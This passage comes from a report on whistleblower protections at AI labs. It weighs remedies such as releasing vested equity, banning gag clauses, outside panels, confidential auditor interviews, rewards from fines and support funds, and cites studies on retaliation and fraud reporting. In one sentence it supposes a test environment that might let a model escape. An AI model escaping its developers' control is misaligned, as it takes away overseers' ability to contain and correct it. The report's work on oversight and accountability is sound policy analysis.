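| Freedom to raise concerns in public without revealing trade secrets | In dispute since the October 2026 dismissals | Some staff do this, without a general written promise | No full public commitment |
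| No retaliation for publishing confidential information about risks after other routes fail | No clear public commitment | No clear public commitment | No clear public commitment |

The signatories accepted that staff should use an anonymous process first once an adequate one exists, but wanted them to stay free to go public until then. A lab that wants to avoid public disclosures therefore has a reason to build the process quickly.

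Outside scores are consistent with this. AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* cites the Future of Life Institute's scores for whether companies explicitly state that confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements can't block safety reports. Anthropic got 10 out of 10, OpenAI and Google each got 7, and Meta and xAI each got zero. Neel Nanda, the only signatory named as a current employee, still leads a research team at Google DeepMind, which is a good sign about Google but only one case.

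### Changing the contracts

The cheapest remedy is to remove the company's power to cancel vested equity when someone criticises it, which costs the company almost nothing unless it meant to use that power. In the earlier example, this cuts the cost of speaking from $1.25 million to zero, or to $100,000 if the company can still bar people from share sales. The board can keep narrow grounds for cancellation, such as theft, and listed companies must be able to recover some executive pay after misstating their accounts.

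OpenAI's May 2024 promise was only a weak test of this remedy, because it came during a scandal. The study of unemployment benefits is better evidence that people report more when they have less to lose. The remedy can fail if the company makes the promise in an email without changing the grant agreement, or if the board can change the equity plan later. The new wording should require the holder's consent to any reversal.

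Equal access to share sales matters mainly at labs whose shares don't trade, such as OpenAI. Nobody has tested whether it makes people speak, but OpenAI did threaten to exclude at least one departing employee who wouldn't sign. A written formula could let every holder, current or former, sell the same percentage of their vested units at the same price. If holders offered more than the buyers wanted, the company would reduce every holder's sale by the same proportion.

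One drawback of this fix is that a company may want to let current staff sell more to keep them. The fix can also fail if the rules exclude anyone "in breach of their obligations" and the company decides who is in breach. An arbitrator should have to confirm the breach before anyone is excluded.

A ban on gag clauses needs to define the criticism it protects. William Saunders, who signed the letter after leaving OpenAI, offers a usable definition in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*. He defines a risk-related concern as an argument that a system is causing harm or could cause it in future. It covers lawful dangers and doesn't require proof. The study of state laws on non-disclosure agreements supports the ban, since people described their employers more critically after the laws changed. Under the ban, the company has to put up with some unfair criticism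 that it can't easily answer.

The ban also leaves confidentiality policies in place, so a lab needs to narrow those too. Saunders separates trade secrets, which a competitor could use to copy a system, from confidential information that gives no competitive advantage, such as internal discussions and safety measures. A lab could use that distinction to keep its methods for filtering training data secret while letting staff tell an approved outsider that a manager had skipped a test.

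### What happened to thirty whistleblowers

Better contracts don't stop a manager from making an employee's life miserable. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) looked at how often that happens outside AI labs. They drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American nonprofit. The cases ran from 1978 to 2020 and covered 15 industries. Where the sources didn't settle a question, Beri and Baker gave a range. The low figure counts only the clear cases, and the high figure adds all the unclear ones.

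| What they looked for | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Retaliation of any kind | 57–67% |
| Harassment | 27–37% |
| Unjust dismissal | 20–30% |
| Damage to the person's career | 43–57% |
| Benefit to the person's career | 17–30% |
| A moral motive | At least 87% |
| A grudge | At least 33% |
| A financial motive | 27% |
| Fear of retaliation as a deterrent | 43–83% |
| Social pressure as a deterrent | 47–77% |
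| Doubt that anyone would act | 40–83% |
| Worry about harming the organisation | 7–17% |

The motives overlap, so someone with a moral reason could also have a grudge. Whistleblowers have an interest in sounding principled, which Beri and Baker tried to correct for by comparing several accounts of each case. The 87% is probably still too high for whistleblowers in general, because people with less principled motives are less likely to end up on a list of notable whistleblowers.

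The sample includes only cases where the report succeeded, so it leaves out people who gave up or never spoke. The retaliation rate could be too low, because frightened people drop out early, or too high, because a complaint that a company handles decently rarely becomes famous. The low figure for worry about harming the organisation doesn't show that belief in a mission silences few people, because anyone it silenced couldn't have entered the sample. The low rate of anonymity, 13%, almost certainly reflects the choice of famous cases.

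The shift towards outside reporting over time is a more reliable finding, because a larger British study found it too. Half of the 30 went outside the organisation with their first report, but at least 83% did so with their last. People who get no answer internally tend to take their concerns outside, so a lab would do well to decide in advance who should receive them.

Beri and Baker knew of only one other paper devoted to designing AI whistleblower policy, Henry Wu's *AI Whistleblowers* (2025). They describe it as more theoretical, so it doesn't give us a second set of cases to check theirs against.

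### Giving staff someone outside to tell

An independent outside recipient is a person or body outside the managers' control that can receive a concern and act on it. Having one should make a report more likely to change something, and make retaliation less likely if managers never learn who made the report. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *Whistleblowing in Focus*, the European Commission launched one version in November 2025, an online tool that lets people anonymously report suspected breaches of the EU's AI Act to the EU AI Office. Someone worried about a danger that breaks no law would still need another recipient.

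AIWI's *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026) advises lawmakers to choose an agency with the power to act, and to protect reports about any kind of risk rather than only those on a fixed list. Without waiting for lawmakers, a lab could appoint a small panel, perhaps a retired safety regulator, a lawyer and an AI researcher with no stake in any lab. The panel's contract should let it read documents, question staff and put a matter before the full board. The lab should pay several years' fees in advance so that it can't cut the panel off after an unwelcome finding.

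The panel would fail if nobody had time to read the reports. Beri and Baker note that the SEC received about 25,000 tips in 2024, and that critics estimate 30 to 50 people sift such tips, which is at least 500 tips per person. A lab's panel would get far fewer reports, but each would take longer to understand.

Protected contact with evaluators covers a different situation, in which staff already talk to outsiders as part of their job. A clear rule wouldn't have prevented every argument over OpenAI's October dismissals, but both sides could have cited it.

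Such a rule could let staff answer any question within the evaluator's assignment unless it concerns a subject on a short written list of restrictions. In doubtful cases, someone outside the product teams would decide within two working days, and staff could answer if no decision came by then. The company couldn't discipline anyone over the contact without first hearing from the evaluator. However, more sensitive material would reach more people, and the rule would do little good if the evaluator kept quiet for fear of losing its access. The rule has no track record yet, although OpenAI's November 2026 agreements with METR and three other assessors might supply one if the agreements protect staff who deal with the assessors.

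Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, recommend that outside reviewers interview staff when checking whether a lab follows its own safety rules. They cite earlier research suggesting that employees may tell a reviewer about problems they haven't told senior managers, but they warn that employees may also censor themselves. Because these reviews check whether the lab follows its existing rules, interviewers should also ask about dangers the rules don't cover.

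Interviewing employees at random is likely to miss a secret that few people know. If three employees out of 400 know about a dangerous shortcut, 30 random interviews have only a 21% chance of including any of them. Interviewing everyone who worked on the model is much better. It also protects those who talk, because managers can't identify them from the list of interviewees.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) take this further in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, which proposes a way to check compliance with treaties. All the relevant employees would visit a building secured by the inspectors, and every visit would last the same time so that nobody could be identified by how long they talked. They acknowledge that this may be impractical at companies with 100,000 staff, and that a company could lie about which employees are relevant. At a lab, the auditor could draw up the list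 independently from code records and calendar invitations. The main burden is staff time. Thirty one-hour interviews take less than one person's working week in total, though the auditor will need a good deal longer for preparation and analysis.

### Paying people who come forward

Financial rewards have the strongest evidence of any remedy here, and nearly all of it comes from fraud cases. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009; final version 2010) traced who first exposed 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17%, the media and industry regulators 13% each, auditors 10%, and the SEC 7%.

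In healthcare, employees exposed 41% of frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. The government pays for much of American healthcare, and the False Claims Act gives people who reveal fraud against the government between 15% and 30% of the money it recovers. Dyck and colleagues concluded that the reward encouraged people to come forward. They controlled for several other differences between healthcare and other industries, but differences they didn't control for may also have contributed to the gap.

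Only 17 of the employees in the study were publicly named, and about 14 of them (82%) alleged dismissal, a forced resignation or a major change in duties. The study found no evidence that the job protection in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act had any effect, but its data ended two years after Congress passed the act.

Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021) provide stronger evidence on rewards in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, the full version of their research on whistleblowers' careers. They used more than 5,000 lawsuits under the False Claims Act. At different times, decisions by three appeals courts raised whistleblowers' expected gains only in the districts under those courts. Dey and colleagues compared those districts with the others before and after each decision. Because judges are assigned to these cases at random, the change was close to an experiment.

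Lawsuits rose by 6.9% where the rewards had improved. The Justice Department also investigated the average claim for 36.5% longer, and a larger share of cases settled. If the extra money had mainly attracted baseless claims, we would expect shorter investigations and a smaller share of settlements.

The whistleblowers' annual income was up to 8.6%, or about $6,500, lower than that of similar colleagues, even ten years later. They could expect a reward of about $140,000. Most found a new job within roughly a year, and Dey and colleagues found that rank-and-file staff suffered most of the losses while more senior people largely escaped them. The researchers found no meaningful social harm, but they measured it by divorces, legal records and traffic violations, which would not show whether whistleblowers lost friends.

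Rewards may also deter misconduct before it happens. The University of Chicago's Booth School of Business describes research in which exposure to state False Claims Acts cut a company's probability of accounting fraud by 7%, and the SEC's programme had a similar effect. Spagnolo and Nyreröd's short survey of the research, *Financial Incentives for Whistleblowers*, calls the evidence on reward schemes "rather encouraging".

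### Why a share of a fine fits AI badly

A reward of this kind has a simple formula:

**Expected reward = chance of a fine × size of the fine × whistleblower's share**

If the danger breaks no law, there is no fine and so no reward. Kiefer (2025), in a law journal, calls conduct that is unsafe but not explicitly illegal the "A.I. Gap". The engineer whose test environment might let a model escape would get nothing, however many people she saved. She might also get nothing if the lab had broken a rule but avoided a fine by fixing the problem as soon as she spoke, even though that is the best possible result.

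The formula can even reward delay. A fine usually grows with the damage or the number of violations, so someone who waits six months may collect more than someone who reports on the first day. Such a delay is tolerable when the harm is an inflated hospital bill, but much less so when the harm could be irreversible.

Whistleblower awards may also be too small to make up for lost equity. The SEC pays 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and, according to Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), only when those penalties exceed $1 million. At that threshold, even the maximum award is about $300,000, far below the $1.25 million of equity in the earlier example. If a critic expected to lose all that equity and saw a 10% chance of a fine, the expected award at a 20% share would cover the loss only if the fine were at least $62.5 million.

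*Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) reports that the SEC's programme has paid $2.2 billion to 444 whistleblowers. That averages about $5 million each, although a few huge awards account for much of the total. In the 2025 financial year, the SEC paid out only about $60 million. When rewards depend on fines, the amount paid varies with the regulator's willingness to impose them.

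Beri and Baker still recommend rewards for reporting breaches of future AI rules, set at a higher percentage of the fine than the SEC pays unless the fines are large enough to make up for a lower one. Such rewards make sense for offenses like chip smuggling, where there is a law to break and a penalty to share. For lawful dangers, a fixed prize might work better. An independent panel could pay a set amount for an early report of a serious hazard that the lab's leaders didn't know about, whether or not anyone had broken a rule. Software companies already pay outsiders for finding security flaws in a similar way, but paying an employee to report a colleague's decision is more delicate, and there is no good evidence on it.

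### Legal help, living costs and acting together

Support reduces L, the loss from retaliation, and can be offered before any fine is imposed. The Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig represented the Right to Warn group for free, and AIWI now offers confidential advice and help in finding a lawyer. A frightened employee often needs advice before acting, if only to learn whom they can report to with legal protection. Beri and Baker cite a study of 26 pharmaceutical whistleblowers in which 13 reported stress-related health problems, such as panic attacks and insomnia, and people in that state make mistakes that a lawyer could prevent.

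Since whistleblowers in the fraud study typically took about a year to find work, a fund could begin by covering twelve months of living costs. At $150,000 a person, supporting six people would cost $900,000, plus legal fees. The unemployment insurance study suggests that a fund should help most where staff distrust their managers. The fund won't replace a large equity grant or give an engineer a visa. Beri and Baker suggest offering S visas, which the United States gives to people who help with certain investigations, but the government would have to want the information.

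A lab that decides who gets the money can refuse the people it most dislikes, and if a campaign group decides, opponents will say it bought the testimony. An independent trustee with published criteria would be safer, and should pay for legal advice even if the person ends up saying nothing.

Collective representation means staff choose people to raise concerns for them, through a union, a works council or an elected committee. It addresses retaliation and the fear of being the only one with a concern. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* mentions an anonymous 2024 survey in which many employees at labs including DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic said they were worried about their employer's approach. If employees don't know that others share their worry, a representative can find out and tell management without naming anyone.

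Lab employees have signed open letters, but there is no record of a lab testing standing employee representation. Unions in mining, aviation and other dangerous industries have bargained over safety for generations, so a board should have someone review that experience before deciding that the idea won't work. Representatives would need paid time and some patience from managers. They might focus on pay, or side with the chief executive against the board, as the signatories of OpenAI's November 2023 letter did. Managers shouldn't choose the representatives, and US labour law forbids employers from dominating a labour organisation.

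### Leaks, false alarms and guarded managers

The strongest objection to all this concerns security. Someone who steals model weights can copy the model, and a description of an unfixed flaw can help an attacker. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at listed companies between 2000 and 2020. In one case, someone from Amazon Web Services noticed a weakness during a compliance review and later used it to access data at the bank Capital One.

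But reporting a safety concern almost never requires sharing the model's weights. The recipient usually needs to know what the test found, who saw the result and what they decided. The lab can show documents in a secure room, log every file a reviewer opens and limit each reviewer to what their part of the work requires. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) also argues that careful design can avoid breaches of trade secrets. The lab's controls protect better against a careless or dishonest reviewer than against an angry employee, who could leak whether or not the channel existed. An outside recipient may reduce the risk of a leak by giving the employee a better option than going to a newspaper.

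Some reports will be false alarms. Suppose an outside panel receives 40 reports in a year, of which 4 describe a real danger. If it recognises 3 of those and wrongly believes 10% of the other 36, it will send the board 3 real dangers and about 4 false alarms. A single report endorsed by the panel should therefore start a quick technical check, which could delay a launch for a few days if the harm couldn't be undone. It shouldn't stop the launch indefinitely.

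In an earlier draft, Dey and colleagues noted that only 30% of the fraud lawsuits ended in a settlement, which raised the worry that many were meritless. The later comparison between courts is more reassuring, and Dyck and colleagues also found, in an earlier version of their study, that rewards helped detection without increasing frivolous suits. Beri and Baker add that the number of false reports matters less than how many succeed, because if a regulator often punishes innocent companies, obeying the rules is no longer worthwhile.

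Companies also fear that rewards will send people straight to the authorities. Dey and colleagues found no fall in the share of whistleblowers who had reported internally before suing, although they couldn't see complaints that never became lawsuits. The SEC limits the problem by treating a person who reports internally, and then comes to it within 120 days, as if they had come to it on the day of their internal report. A prize panel could copy this rule. It is less clear whether money weakens people's moral reasons for reporting, and Beri and Baker describe the experiments as conflicting.

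There is less evidence on whether managers will stop speaking frankly. A research director who expects every doubtful remark to reach an outsider may phone instead of writing, or bring a lawyer into the meeting. Safety would suffer if engineers could no longer raise half-formed worries. The rules can help by protecting reports about decisions and test results, and by letting the recipient ignore offhand remarks. The lab can also require a short written record of every major launch decision, including who disagreed. Even managers who avoid email would have to sign it. The staff survey should ask whether discussion has become more guarded, so that the lab can notice before guardedness becomes a habit.

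### How direct the evidence is

No lab has had a proper comparison group, so even a remedy tried in a lab may not be well tested. The grades below show where the evidence comes from, and the next column gives its main weakness.

| Remedy | Pressure it acts on | Best evidence | Main weakness of that evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate vested equity from speech | Money | Tested in labs, at OpenAI in 2024 | Scandal and release came together |
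| Equal access to share sales | Money | Argued from theory | Shows a threat, not what removing it does |
| Ban gags on risk-related criticism | Contract | Tested in labs and in other industries | Lab test was weak; state laws concerned unlawful conduct |
| Independent outside recipient | Retaliation, doubt that anyone will act | Tested in other industries | Hard to separate from rewards and legal powers |
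| Protected contact with evaluators | Contract, retaliation | Argued from theory | Only a disputed lab case |
| Rewards from fines | Money | Tested in other industries | Fraud is illegal and produces fines |
| Legal and financial support | Money, retaliation | Tested in other industries, for lost wages | Lab staff lose far larger sums |
| Confidential auditor interviews | Retaliation, social ties | Argued from theory, with some support from auditing | No comparison of interviews with other channels |
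| Collective representation | Retaliation, social ties | Argued from theory | Experience of unionised industries still needs a review |

The second column omits mission because none of these remedies changes what people believe. A committed employee who thinks criticism will help a worse competitor may not use any of these channels. An outside recipient shared by several labs might help, since it could raise a common danger without embarrassing one company, but this idea is also theoretical.

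### Where to start and what to measure

A lab with limited time should begin with remedies that are quick to adopt and easy to check, even if slower ones have better evidence behind them. Before changing anything, it should run an anonymous survey, because without a baseline nobody will know in a year whether the changes worked.

1. **In the first month,** the board removes the power to cancel vested equity over criticism and ends gags on risk-related concerns. It writes to everyone under an old agreement, and offers people with mutual agreements a release that binds both sides.
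2. **Before the next share sale,** it adopts the equal-access formula. A listed lab can skip this step after checking that nobody can release some holders from a lock-up and refuse others.
3. **Within three months,** it publishes the rule on talking to evaluators, including the list of restricted subjects.
4. **Within six months,** it appoints the outside panel and pays an independent trustee to run the support fund.
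5. **Before the year ends,** an auditor interviews everyone on the team behind one major release.

Staff can organise their own representation at any time, and the lab should agree early not to obstruct it. It is up to governments to set up rewards paid from fines. A fixed prize can wait until the panel has handled enough cases to know what a useful report looks like.

| Measure after a year | Encouraging result | What could mislead |
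|---|---|---|
| Former staff with a written release | Everyone, apart from people who refused | Letters that promise only not to enforce |
| Share of vested units that critics could sell | The same as for everyone else | No critic wanted to sell |
| Staff who saw a serious problem and reported it | A clear rise from the baseline | People define "serious" differently |
| Time to settle a question about evaluators | Two working days or less | Staff stop asking |
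| Problems first heard in auditor interviews | Falling after the first round | Staff don't trust the auditor |
| Decisions that changed after a report | At least one that staff can name | Managers count trivial changes |

Suppose 60 people surveyed saw a serious problem in the first year and 6 of them reported it. If 9 out of 60 report one the next year, the increase could easily be chance. If 18 do, it almost certainly isn't, though something other than the new rules might have caused it. A small lab may need two years to see a clear difference.

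If reports rise, as they should at first, but no decisions change, the board should give the panel more power before encouraging anyone else to risk using it.
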